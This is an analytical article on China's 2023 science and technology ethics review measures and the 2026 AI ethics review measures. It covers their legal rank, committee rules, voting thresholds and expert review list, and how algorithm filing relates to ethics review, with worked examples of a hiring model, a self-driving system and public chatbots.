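# China's 2023 science and technology ethics review measures and AI research

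## What the measures are and where they came from

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) are Chinese government rules that require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to put certain research through an ethics review before it begins. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies issued them in 2023, and they took effect on 1 December that year. An institution's own ethics committee, of at least seven members, reviews the work, and outside experts then carry out a second review for a short list of riskier activities. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), a note by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, calls the Measures an important step towards a system of review, because the earlier documents were general and hard to put into practice. Others question the committee's independence and the Measures' force, because the committee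 belongs to the institution whose research it judges and the Measures set no specific penalties of their own.

The rules cover technology development as well as academic science, so a company's product research can fall under them. Article 2, in the English translation published as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University), lists the work that needs review:

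- research with human participants, which includes research that uses personal data
- research with laboratory animals
- research that involves neither directly but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
- anything else for which Chinese law or national provisions demand an ethics review

An AI project can fall under the first item if it uses people's data, or under the third if the finished system could affect public order or health. Article 4 also requires institutions working in AI, the life sciences or medicine to set up a committee if their research involves "sensitive" areas, a term the Measures do not define.

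### From medical ethics to all of science

Ethics review in China first focused on medicine and the life sciences. According to 顾 and colleagues, official attention widened to science in general as gene editing and AI advanced, and from 2019 the state issued a series of policy documents on science ethics. The first they list is the plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, an advisory body of experts.

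In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, and investigators in Guangdong province later found that he had forged ethics review papers. The party leadership approved the plan for the commission in July 2019. The timing makes a connection likely, and two provisions of the 2023 Measures fit the case closely. The list of activities that need expert review includes basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos, and the first violation in Article 47 is obtaining an ethics approval by fraud or forging one. But the notice that issued the Measures does not mention the case, and the Han Kun lawyers attribute the wider scope to gene editing and AI in general. The scandal was probably one of several pressures behind the Measures, and it does little to explain why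 they cover AI.

The statutory basis followed in December 2021, when the national legislature revised the Science and Technology Progress Law. Article 103 of the revised law requires research institutions, universities and companies to set up and carry out ethics review. In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics, a joint policy document rather than a law. Officials call it the "top-level design" for the field, and Article 1 of the 2023 Measures cites the Opinions and the Progress Law as the basis for the Measures. The five principles in Article 3 of the Measures also come from the Opinions: human well-being, respect for the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness.

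In February 2023, the National Health Commission and three other agencies issued measures on the ethics review of life science and medical research involving people. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) followed in April with a draft for all fields, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *(Trial) Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Reviews*. The final text is dated 7 September 2023, but MOST published it on 8 October, which left institutions less than eight weeks to prepare before it took effect.

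The scope hardly changed between the draft and the final text, which 顾 and colleagues take as a sign that the drafters knew what they wanted and met no serious opposition. The final version added a duty to comply with China's constitution and laws, where the draft article on principles had mentioned only ethics norms. It also encouraged institutions to seek certification of their review work. The most consequential change concerned the special rules that other ministries make for their own fields. Under the draft, these rules took precedence only if they were no less strict than the Measures. Article 54 of the final text requires only that they conform to the "spirit" of the Measures. Each ministry can therefore adjust how demanding review is in its field, as the industry ministry later did for AI.

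### Issuing bodies and legal rank

Ten bodies signed the notice that issued the 2023 Measures, which stands at the head of the official Chinese text, 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) (科技部 is MOST's Chinese name):

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
- the National Health Commission
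- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology
- the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission

Most of these bodies fund, run or represent research. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that had already written rules for algorithms, is not among them. MOST interprets the Measures and guides supervision nationwide, while provincial authorities and the ministries supervise institutions in their own areas.

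The notice also records that the Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the text. The commission is a Communist Party body that was created in March 2023 to direct science policy and ranks above the ministries. Its agreement does not raise the legal rank of the Measures, but it shows officials and the heads of state universities and institutes that the party leadership wants the Measures carried out.

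The 2023 Measures have a low legal rank. In China, statutes passed by the national legislature rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank above the departmental rules that a ministry adopts by formal order. Below all of them are "normative documents" (规范性文件), which a ministry can issue by simple notice. The Measures do not state their rank, but they appear to be normative documents. MOST issued them by notice, as document 167 of 2023 in one of its own series, and its website keeps them in a folder named "gfxwj", which matches the pinyin initials of the Chinese term.

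As a normative document, the 2023 Measures cannot create a fine or any other administrative penalty, under China's Administrative Penalty Law, or a new licence, under the Administrative Licensing Law. Such a document can spell out a duty that already exists in statute, lay down a procedure, and instruct the offices and institutions that answer to the issuing ministries. The Measures keep within these limits. They refer to other laws for penalties, and they leave approval to the institution's own committee rather than a government office. Even after an expert review, the government side returns an opinion, and the committee bases its decision on it. As a result, the Measures probably constrain state universities more than private companies. A state university has a ministry or a province above it that can investigate it and that controls its budget. Many private firms have no such superior,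 and Article 49 leaves investigating them to the provincial science department.

The Measures are binding and have no expiry date, even though their title includes the word "trial" (试行). The word means that the government expects to revise them once it has experience with them.

### How filing differs from ethics review

AI developers in China also face a separate duty called filing, the registration of algorithms and generative AI services with the internet regulator. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces this duty to two sets of rules. Since March 2022, a company that runs a recommendation algorithm with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" has had to file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment. This category includes personalised feeds, search filters, rankings and systems that dispatch work. Since January 2023, filing has also applied to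 deep synthesis, meaning text, voices, music, images or virtual people generated by software, and both the suppliers of the technology and the companies that run the service must file. Chatbots and other generative services go through a similar procedure before the public may use them. Filing therefore happens at about the time a service is released, after the developer has chosen the data, trained the model and settled on a purpose. Ethics review starts while the project is still a plan and continues with follow-up reviews during the work. A laboratory that trains a highly persuasive model but never offers it to the public doesn't have to file anything, though it may well need an ethics review. Only ethics review comes early enough to stop a project that could do harm before release, for instance through an experiment on people.

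### The 2026 AI Measures

The 2023 Measures treat AI as one field among many. MIIT, the industry ministry, drafted a version for AI alone and posted it on its website on 7 August 2025 in the name of eleven bodies. The draft is available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text is titled the Measures for Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) and has ten issuing departments. The Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the financial regulator dropped out after the draft, and the Ministry of Education joined.

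These 2026 AI Measures were issued on 20 March 2026, though published accounts give dates as late as 3 April. The MIIT notice, as reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), is dated 20 March, and the departments made it public on 2 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 April, and some commentaries took that for the day of issue. Article 37 puts the measures into force on the day of issue. 中科院物理所's *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics that reprints the Chinese text, also gives that day as 20 March. The rules were therefore formally in force for almost two weeks before the public could read them.

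Seven of the ten signatories of the 2026 notice had also signed the 2023 Measures. The academies of social sciences and engineering and the military commission signed only the 2023 Measures. The three new signatories are the central bank, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning. The Cyberspace Administration, the regulator in charge of filing, now supports ethics review as well. The 2026 notice mentions no approval by a party commission. Like the 2023 text, it is a ministerial notice with a document number and relies on other laws for penalties. English-language reports have called it a "guideline", which is too weak because it imposes duties, and a "regulation", which suggests a higher legal rank than it has.

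MIIT has the leading role. Article 29 leaves the overall guidance of science ethics to MOST but assigns AI ethics governance to MIIT, together with other departments, and Article 36 makes MIIT the main interpreter of the text. The text reflects MIIT's job of developing Chinese industry. Its first article names the healthy development of the AI industry as an aim, which the 2023 Measures do not, and a chapter on services and promotion comes before any duty to submit to review. That chapter provides for standards, training, and help for small companies with their reviews. The text also introduces the service centre, an outside body that can carry out AI ethics reviews for institutions that have no committee or whose committee is not capable of doing them. In May 2026, MIIT began to pilot the arrangements, starting in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, as Xinhua's *China launches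 pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported.

The draft required only institutions "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee, which would have given a reluctant company an easy excuse not to. The final text is firmer because its Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which bases the duty on the sensitivity of the research, not the institution's means. The drafters also removed respect for intellectual property from the list of principles and added the protection of privacy.

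The 2023 Measures still apply alongside the 2026 AI Measures. An explanation for companies by 工业和信息化部 (MIIT), *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes the 2023 Measures as the general rule for all fields and the AI Measures as their adaptation to AI. Under Article 35 of the AI Measures, the 2023 Measures and other relevant law govern whatever the AI Measures leave out. For example, the AI Measures do not set the majority a committee needs for a decision, so the two-thirds rule of 2023 still applies. They do set a deadline of three working days for an appeal, which AI developers must meet even though the 2023 Measures have no deadline. Medical AI may also fall under a third set of rules. The Han Kun lawyers expected the health ministry's rules of February 2023 to apply alongside the 2023 Measures to research involving people, with the health rules likely to take priority where they are more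 specific.

The newer text also ties ethics review to filing. The 2023 Measures already waived expert review where the state controls an activity by administrative approval or similar means and makes ethical compliance part of that control. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures applies the waiver to AI and names registration and filing for deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. MIIT presents this as lightening the burden on companies. The waiver removes only the second, outside review, and the institution's own committee must still examine the project. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a favourable commentary with a full translation, states that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article in the translated text contains that requirement.

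## Taking an AI project through committee review

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a model on old CVs and hiring decisions so that it can rank job applicants. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, the project leader must first assess the project's ethics risks, using a method written by the company's ethics committee. If the assessment shows that the project falls within the scope of Article 2, the leader must apply to the committee and wait for its approval.

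The person who wants to run the project therefore makes the first judgment, and the rules offer little help with it. Article 52 defines ethics risk as research or development risk identified "from an ethical perspective", which is close to circular. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) warn in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, an article in *Chinese Medical Ethics*, that institutions will find it hard to measure such risks and have few methods for doing so. The one official guideline they recommend is the drug regulator's guidance on the benefits and risks of new medicines, which would not help much with a hiring model.

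### The scope test

The hiring model needs review because it uses personal data, which Article 2 classes as research with human participants. The article sets no minimum for the amount of data or the level of risk. The National Health Commission's 2023 rules for life science and medical research (*涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法*) are more lenient. They allow an exemption for research using lawfully obtained public data or anonymised data, provided that it harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The science and technology ethics measures contain no such exemption. A laboratory that trains a model on public posts by identifiable people would therefore need a review, though fully anonymised data may fall outside the rule because Chinese privacy law does not treat it as personal information.

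The item on laboratory animals will seldom matter for AI, except in work such as testing brain implants. A project that uses neither people nor animals, such as software that controls a chemical plant, can still fall under the third item, on wider risks such as those to health or public order. That item covers anything that "may" pose such a risk. Low-risk projects are still in scope, but they are eligible for a simplified review.

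Article 2 of the 2026 AI Measures has a shorter test, covering AI research and development within China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Human dignity is a new criterion, and it suits cases such as unfair hiring or humiliating deepfakes. The test no longer lists the use of personal data as a separate trigger, but the 2023 Measures still apply, so a developer would be unwise to read this as an exemption.

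Local rules can be broader. In Chongqing, a city of provincial rank, the science bureau's ethics review guide, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (重庆市科学技术局, 2024), took effect in February 2025. It lists the management, development, supply and use of AI, including sales, procurement and consumption, as work that needs review. Read literally, the guide would require a company in Chongqing to get an ethics review to buy a chatbot subscription. The bureau can hardly have meant that, and it describes the guide as general guidance.

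### The duty to have a committee

A project can need review even if the institution has no duty to set up a committee. Under Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, that duty depends on whether the institution does "sensitive" research, and other institutions may set up a committee if they need one. The Han Kun lawyers regretted that the government had not defined "sensitive", since which companies have the duty depends on its meaning. They read the duty as covering companies that work in a sensitive field and have a considerable need for reviews, such as developers of drugs and medical devices. They expected MOST to issue guidance on this question.

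The AI Measures did not settle which institutions must set up a committee, because their Article 9 dropped the draft's test of an institution's means and only refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures. Geopolitechs takes Article 9 to cover every university, research institute and company that develops AI. The narrower reading is more convincing, because Article 4 imposes the duty only where research is sensitive, and Article 12 of the AI Measures provides for institutions that have no committee. A company that builds the hiring model could argue either way, since the model processes personal data and affects people's livelihoods, but no official text classifies recruitment as sensitive.

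### Members and outside reviewers

Article 7 requires at least seven members, including a chair and one or more deputies. They must include:

- specialists in the relevant science or technology
- experts in fields such as ethics and law
- members of different sexes
- members from outside the institution
- in ethnic autonomous areas, people who know local conditions

Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again. For AI committees, the 2026 text adds that the experts should cover AI technology and its applications as well as ethics and law. Neither text sets a minimum share of outsiders or requires a lay member, so a technology company could meet the 2023 requirement with an engineer from a friendly firm. The health ministry's rules do call for "people from society" who do not belong to the institution.

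Today's committees also vary in competence, according to Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University, one of the medical ethicists whose comments 张 (2026) collected in *AI与伦理*. He argues that no committee can know every new technology, so each needs a specialist in the field under review or at least an independent adviser. His examples come from biomedicine, but a hospital committee reviewing its first machine-learning project has the same problem.

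Article 13 of the 2023 Measures requires a qualified outside committee to do the review, on a written commission, in three situations: the institution's own committee is not up to the task, the institution has no committee, or the researcher has no institution. The third situation covers freelance developers, but CSET's English translation obscures it. The Chinese text has "无单位人员开展科技活动", meaning research by people who belong to no work unit. CSET's version describes an institution that has no committee and "has no personnel to carry out S&T activities", which makes little sense, because an institution without research staff would have nothing to review. 周 and colleagues also read the Chinese as covering independent researchers, and they welcome the change because such researchers previously had to attach themselves to an institution. They add that nobody has yet worked out how to follow up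 on these projects.

Under the AI Measures, all three groups go to a service centre instead. Provincial authorities or ministries may set up these centres within existing organisations, and each centre must have full-time qualified staff and accept official supervision. A centre can also carry out expert reviews, but the final text, unlike the draft, bars it from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same project.

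MIIT and its partner departments announced the AI Measures in early April 2026, before there was a network of centres. MIIT's six-month pilot, in which selected cities were to build committees and centres, began only on 1 June. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a notice from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports that the pilot directs organisations without a committee to local centres. A small developer outside the selected cities may have had no centre to use. Commissioning another institution's committee under the 2023 Measures seems the sensible substitute, but the AI Measures do not mention it.

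### The application

The 2023 Measures require a general application file containing the project's purpose and plan, its likely risks and the precautions against them, an emergency plan, the team's experience and ethics training, the source of funds, a declaration of conflicts of interest, consent forms, proof of where the data came from, and a signed promise to follow the rules.

The AI Measures require more technical detail. For the hiring model, the company would have to describe how the algorithm works, where the CVs came from and how it obtained them, how it will test the model, what product will result, and which employers and applicants the product is for. It would also have to assess the risks of the expected use and explain how it will monitor and control them.

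The 2025 draft required the risk assessment to cover "the intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology, in CSET's translation, but the final text mentions only risks from the technology's expected application. Many of the worst harms from AI come from uses the developer did not intend, such as fraud with a voice-cloning tool, and a company can now submit a complete file without discussing them unless the committee asks. The committee can ask because the list gives only the main contents of a file, and the 2023 Measures let a committee request any other material it considers necessary.

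Much also depends on the application form. The sample form in Chongqing's guide, which predates the AI Measures, has one box for research risks and none for data or algorithms.

Once the file arrives, the committee decides whether to accept it and which procedure to use. If the file is incomplete, the committee must list everything missing at once, so that it can't keep sending the applicant away. The committee has 30 calendar days from acceptance to decide. It can extend this period in special cases if it states a new deadline, and the rules set no limit on the extension.

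### What the committee examines

Article 15 of the 2023 Measures lists the review criteria for all fields, and its fifth item covers data and algorithms. Data handling must comply with national rules on data security and personal information. The design and use of algorithms, models and systems must follow principles of fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability. The committee also checks the emergency plans and the protection of users' rights. The item does not explain how an applicant might show that a system meets the principles.

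The 2026 AI Measures turn these principles into six groups of questions. The table sets them beside the nearest provisions of 2023.

| 2026 criterion | Nearest provision in 2023 | Evidence under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; reasonable balance of risk and benefit | A case for the project's value, weighed against its risks |
| Fairness | Fairness and justice, by name only | Standards for choosing training data; steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" |
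| Controllability and trustworthiness | Reliability and controllability; emergency plans | Robustness in open, extreme or disrupted conditions; means for users to intervene; monitoring and emergency plans |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency, by name only | Disclosure of purpose, operating logic and risks; technical methods that make the system easier to explain |
| Traceable responsibility | Qualifications of staff | Logs that cover data, algorithms, models and systems; staff qualifications |
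| Privacy | Compliance with data and privacy rules | Protective measures at each stage of data handling |

"Algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨) refers to systems that put excessive pressure on people, for instance by setting ever shorter deadlines for delivery riders. For the hiring model, the fairness questions would probably matter most. Past hiring decisions may reflect prejudice, so the committee should ask how the company chose its data and whether it compared the model's results for men and women.

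The new questions are an improvement because they cover things a committee can check, such as a log or a test plan, but they set no thresholds. Each committee must decide how much bias is acceptable, how robust a system must be, and whether to require test results or accept a description of planned tests, so two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same file. SESEC reports that the pilot is to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases, which may make decisions more consistent.

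The final text softened some of the draft's requirements. The draft required logs precise enough to locate the stage at which something went wrong and identify who was responsible. 新民晚报's *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), a newspaper essay on the draft, singled out this provision as part of building ethics into the whole life of a system. The final version requires "sufficient" information and full traceability but omits the wording about identifying who was responsible. It does, however, add a separate heading for privacy, which the draft lacked.

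### The vote

A review meeting needs at least five members, including members from the different categories in Article 7. The committee can call in the applicant to explain the plan and can invite outside advisers, who have no vote. A decision needs the agreement of at least two thirds of the members present, which means four votes when five members attend.

The size of the committee makes no difference to this minimum. The health ministry's rules require more than half of *all* members, so the number of votes rises with the size of the committee:

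| Members on the committee | Votes needed under the health ministry's rules | Fewest votes that can approve under the 2023 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 21 | 11 | 4 |

The 2023 rule requires approval by two-thirds of the members present, so it is laxer than the health rules only when many members are absent. In a committee of 15, the health rules require eight votes. The 2023 rule requires four if five members attend, eight if 11 attend, and ten if all 15 attend.

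周 and colleagues attribute the change to the needs of institutions outside medicine, arguing that new committees and small institutions could not otherwise be sure of getting their reviews done. The arithmetic only partly supports this. A committee of the minimum size, seven, needs four votes under the health rules. Under the 2023 Measures it needs four if five or six members attend and five if all seven do, so the new rule never makes approval easier for a committee of that size. The benefit begins at eight members and grows with committee size, so the rule mostly helps large committees with poor attendance. A quorum of half the membership, with a minimum of five, would have helped new committees without letting four members approve a project for a committee of 15.

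The 2023 Measures allow four outcomes: approval, approval after changes, a new review after changes, or rejection. The AI Measures list only three, leaving out approval after changes. Geopolitechs translates the middle option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese words, 修改后再审, mean a new review after modification, and MIIT uses the same words in its explanation. If the committee wants better bias tests for the hiring model, the company must therefore bring the revised plan back for another decision. However, the list in the AI Measures ends with "等" ("and so on"), so a committee could perhaps still approve a project subject to small corrections.

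An applicant who disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal in writing, but only to the same committee. Under the AI Measures, the applicant has three working days to appeal, and the committee must decide again within seven working days if the grounds are sufficient. Job seekers whose CVs went into the model cannot appeal an approval, though anyone may file a complaint with the institution or the authorities.

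### Simplified and emergency review

Two committee members can review a project without a full meeting if its risk is minimal, if it makes only small changes to an approved plan, or if it is due for a follow-up review and has not changed much. The 2023 Measures define minimal risk as the ordinary risk of daily life or of a medical check-up. The AI Measures keep only the comparison with daily life, because the risks of a check-up are not comparable to those of software.

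Under the simplified procedure, the chair picks two or more reviewers, who can approve a project but cannot reject it. If any of them gives a negative opinion or has doubts about the content, or if they disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. This is a sound protection for applicants and gives a worried reviewer an easy way to involve colleagues. It doesn't help if the chair picks reviewers who are unlikely to worry, and none of them has to come from outside. The health ministry's rules require the reviewers to report their opinion at a committee meeting. The 2023 Measures dropped that step and require only that the decision state why the simplified procedure applied.

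Emergency review is for events such as epidemics and disasters, so a company's hurry to launch a product would not qualify. The committee should normally finish the review within 72 hours. Under the 2023 Measures, a specialist in the field must attend, as a member or an adviser, and nobody may use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards. Under the AI Measures, the time limit is the same, but committees invite outside advisers only "when necessary".

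### Follow-up and joint projects

After approving a project, the committee must normally carry out a follow-up review at least every 12 months to check whether the team has kept to its plan, whether the safeguards work and whether the risks have changed. The interval is six months for work on the expert review list. The committee can suspend or end the project.

In the year between reviews, the company could retrain its hiring model several times, add new data and sell the model to a different kind of employer. The rules require the project leader to report promptly any change that may alter the risks, and the committee can then order a new review. The rules do not define which changes count, so the committee again depends on the leader's judgment. If the leader reports nothing important, two members can handle the annual check under the simplified procedure. The rules also do not specify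 whether follow-up continues once the finished product is on sale.

Institutions that work together can agree to recognise one another's reviews. Liu, in the comments that 张 collected, cautions that this does not mean skipping review. Before it starts, an international project within the scope of Article 2 must pass any ethics review that each partner's country requires.

### Can an institution review itself?

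The institution that stands to gain from a project also supplies the people who judge it at almost every step. The company that wants to sell the hiring model sets up the committee, pays for it and provides its staff. The 2023 Measures contain three main safeguards: some members must come from outside the institution, members with a conflict of interest must withdraw, and Article 4 requires the institution to take effective measures to protect the committee's independence. Article 47 also makes interference with a review a violation. Chongqing's guide adds that members must declare any conflict for each project, the committee must record the declarations, and a member with a conflict takes no part in the discussion or the vote.

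These safeguards work better against a member's private interest than against the institution's. The recusal rule keeps a researcher from voting on her own project. But the Measures do not define a conflict of interest, and ordinary employment probably does not count as one, since most committees could not meet if it did. An engineer whose bonus depends on the company's sales can probably vote on its main product. The outside member is a weak check, because in a meeting of five with one outsider, the four insiders have just enough votes to decide without the outsider.

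In-house review still has advantages. Colleagues understand the work, can see when it changes, and can raise a problem before anyone has spent much money. Hospitals have long run their ethics committees this way, and no ministry could examine every AI project in China. Service centres are further removed from the projects, but the institution under review commissions them. They also serve institutions that lack a capable committee, so a company with a compliant one has no reason to use them.

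The drafters relied on a second review for the riskiest work. They could instead have made in-house review more independent, for example by reserving a third of the seats for outsiders or requiring at least one outside vote for approval. 周 and colleagues describe the second review as a move from "the unit decides" to "the experts decide". The hiring model is probably not on the expert review list, so the unit would still make the final decision on that project.

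## Expert review, registration and penalties

A project leaves its institution's sole control only if it falls on the expert review list, an annex to the 2023 Measures with seven kinds of activity. Four are biomedical, such as basic research that alters human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants. The other three concern AI. Translated closely from the official Chinese text, they cover the research and development of:

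- human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's subjective behaviour, emotions, life and health
- algorithm models, applications and systems that have the ability to mobilise public opinion and society and to guide social consciousness
- automated decision systems with a high degree of autonomy, for settings with risks such as those to safety or personal health

The 2026 AI Measures have their own list, and MIIT's explanation gives its three entries in the same words. MOST publishes the general list. MIIT and MOST publish the AI list with other departments, and they can add or remove entries without reissuing the Measures. Brain implants appear only on the general list, which still applies, so a team writing AI software for an implant trial should check both lists.

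### What the entries cover

Neither text defines the terms in these entries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a late-2023 newsletter from an AI safety organisation, called some of the categories unclear and noted that the entry on decision systems could cover a broad range of AI.

The term "human-machine fusion" (人机融合) clearly applies to a powered limb or a headset that reads brain signals. It is less clear whether it applies to an app that people only talk to, even if they become very attached to it.

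In Chinese, the entry on public opinion joins two abilities with 和 ("and"), so on a strict reading it covers only systems that can both mobilise people and guide what they think. CSET's translation has "or", which makes the entry wider. Geopolitechs goes further and translates the first ability as a capability to "influence" public opinion, which almost any news app has. The filing rules set a lower threshold than the Chinese entry, because either "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for social mobilisation is enough. A service may therefore have to file without being on the expert review list.

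The law firm Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research?* offers three tests for whether an activity belongs on the list: how mature and controllable the technology is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the activity is necessary. These tests are sensible, but they aren't in the Measures, and Article 25 refers only to emerging activities that may pose relatively large ethical risks.

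Under Article 5, the institution's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, and no outside body has to confirm a decision that it is not. A company that reads the entries narrowly can therefore keep a project's review in house, and the authorities would learn of this only through a complaint, an inspection or an accident.

### The panel

Once the committee has approved a listed project, the institution applies for expert review. Under the AI Measures, centrally owned state enterprises apply to the relevant ministry, as do universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies. All other institutions apply to the provincial authority. In a joint project, the lead institution applies. The file contains the original application, the committee's opinion and anything else the authority asks for.

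The authority then appoints a panel of at least five people, including experts in ethics and law. In the Chinese text of Article 28, the minimum of five covers the whole panel, though CSET's English translation appears to require five technical experts plus ethicists and lawyers. Members of the committee that approved the project can't sit on the panel, and panellists must declare any direct interest in the case.

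The panel can only agree or disagree, and its opinion needs the support of two thirds of all its members, or four votes on a panel of five. Absences don't lower this threshold as they do in a committee. Read literally, the rule applies to negative opinions as well as positive ones, so a panel that splits three to two can't deliver either. The Measures don't provide for such a split, but the authority would presumably ask the panel to deliberate again or appoint more experts.

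The authority must return the opinion within 30 days of receiving the application. The 2023 Measures qualify this limit with "generally", which the AI Measures omit. In an emergency, the usual 72-hour limit in the 2023 Measures covers both the committee's review and the expert review, and the AI Measures allot 36 of those hours to the committee.

Under Article 29 of the 2023 Measures, the expert panel reviews the committee's opinion, checking whether it complies with law and ethics requirements and whether it assesses the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. The experts must judge reasonableness in light of the needs of technological development and China's actual level of science and technology, which gives an applicant room to argue that a strict condition would hold the field back. They may also examine whatever else they think necessary under Article 29, and question the committee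 and the researchers under Article 30. But they don't have to run the system, inspect its code or test it for dangerous behaviour. A panel can fulfil its duty by reading a well-written file and agreeing with it, and it may have no test results to look at if the committee never asked for a test.

Expert review is still a real check on a careless or compliant committee, and 周 and colleagues welcomed it as a new model for handling larger ethical risks. It also seems to bind the institution, because Article 47 makes it a violation to start a listed project that has not passed expert review. A committee could therefore hardly approve a project after the panel had disagreed, even though Article 32 might seem to allow this by having the committee make the final decision "according to" the panel's opinion.

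The AI Measures let authorities delegate expert review to a service centre. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research arm of MIIT, is preparing a centre that will review projects and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). The ban on reviewing the same project twice doesn't stop a centre from advising a company on a project and then conducting its expert review, which would create a similar conflict of interest.

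### When filing replaces the panel

Many listed AI projects may never reach an expert panel, because Article 34 of the 2023 Measures and Article 26 of the AI Measures waive expert review when the state already controls the activity and makes compliance with ethics requirements part of that control. A filing requirement can count as state control.

It is unclear whether filing meets the second condition. The best evidence that it does comes from Zhong Lun, which notes that Article 7 of the recommendation rules and Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules both require providers to have a system for ethics review. Article 4 of the deep synthesis rules also requires respect for social morality and ethics. Zhong Lun adds that, in practice, a working ethics committee had become a vital criterion when AI companies filed their algorithms. But a regulator can check that a committee exists without reading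 any of its decisions. If the filing process checks nothing else about ethics, the exemption is nearly circular. The company skips the outside panel because it has filed, and the filing satisfies the ethics condition because the company has an internal committee.

Critics can also object that filing mostly tests content. Concordia AI described a draft standard of October 2023 for the security reviews that generative AI providers must complete to register. Its 31 items fell into five groups, including breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination and violations of other people's rights. Testers were to check a sample of 4,000 items of training data by hand, at least 96% of which had to pass, and to put 1,000 questions to the model, with a pass rate of at least 90%. Concordia AI judged that neither this draft nor the existing registration and security reviews focused on the dangers of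 frontier models, the most capable general systems. Regulators may have added tests in the three years since, but the draft shows that they designed the procedure mainly to check content.

Defenders of the exemption can fairly reply that filing is compulsory for the services it covers and gives regulators access to them at about the time of release. Generative AI services must complete filing before the public can use them, while Article 24 of the recommendation rules, which the deep synthesis rules follow, allows up to ten working days after launch. Filing can also involve tests, which an expert panel need not request. MIIT, which leads on AI ethics, also helps to administer the recommendation rules, according to *Translation*, Toner, Creemers and Webster's (2022) English version of them. A second expert committee might add little for a news feed or video generator whose main danger is what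 it shows the public.

The reply is weaker for harms that arise earlier or have little to do with content. Companies file shortly before or after launch, whereas the panel would have seen the plan. Under Article 26, expert review "may" be waived, but the article does not name who decides or require the company to have filed first. A developer that expects to file at the end of a project might therefore skip the panel at the start, and no outsider would examine the work in between. The exemption should not help a developer that never plans to offer the system as a service, since it would never file.

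### A driving system

A private company's plan to develop software that drives cars on public roads without human supervision is one of the clearest examples of the third AI entry, because the software would be a highly autonomous decision system whose mistakes could kill someone.

The committee has 30 days from accepting the file to review the project. If it passes the project, the company applies to the province, which has another 30 days to return the panel's opinion. The two reviews therefore take about 60 days, plus the time the company needs to prepare the second application and the committee needs to issue its final decision, for which the rules set no separate limit. The committee can extend its 30 days in a complex case.

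After approval, the committee must carry out a follow-up review at least every six months. If the company later decides to remove the safety driver from its test cars, that is probably a major change in risk, and both reviews start again. The panel may not be needed if the government already licenses the tests and makes ethical compliance a condition of the licence. Article 26 does not name vehicles, but its list of areas ends with "等" ("and so on"), and the general exemption in Article 34 isn't limited to particular fields.

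The entry is less clear about software that steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. It doesn't refer to any scale of automation, so the committee has to decide whether such a system has "a high degree" of autonomy.

### A public chatbot

A company that plans a general chatbot for the public needs committee approval because the project is likely to use personal data and could affect public order. Whether it also needs expert review depends first on the entry about opinion. A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about politics and history could plausibly both mobilise them and shape their views, while one that only handles refunds for a shop could not.

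Even if the general chatbot is on the list, the company will probably rely on Article 26, because that article names generative AI services. A committee would likely review the chatbot for up to 30 days, and the company would then complete the filing before release, without review by an expert panel.

A companion chatbot is harder to classify. Xinhua listed emotional dependence among the increasingly prominent risks that prompted the 2026 pilot, and a companion may affect a lonely user's feelings more than a headset does. But the first AI entry does not cover the chatbot if "fusion" requires a physical or neural link. The chatbot may also fall under the 2026 rules on humanlike interactive services, which 解 and colleagues list among China's main AI regulations. Article 26 does not name those rules, but a companion that generates its replies may still be exempt through generative AI filing.

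### A general model with dangerous abilities

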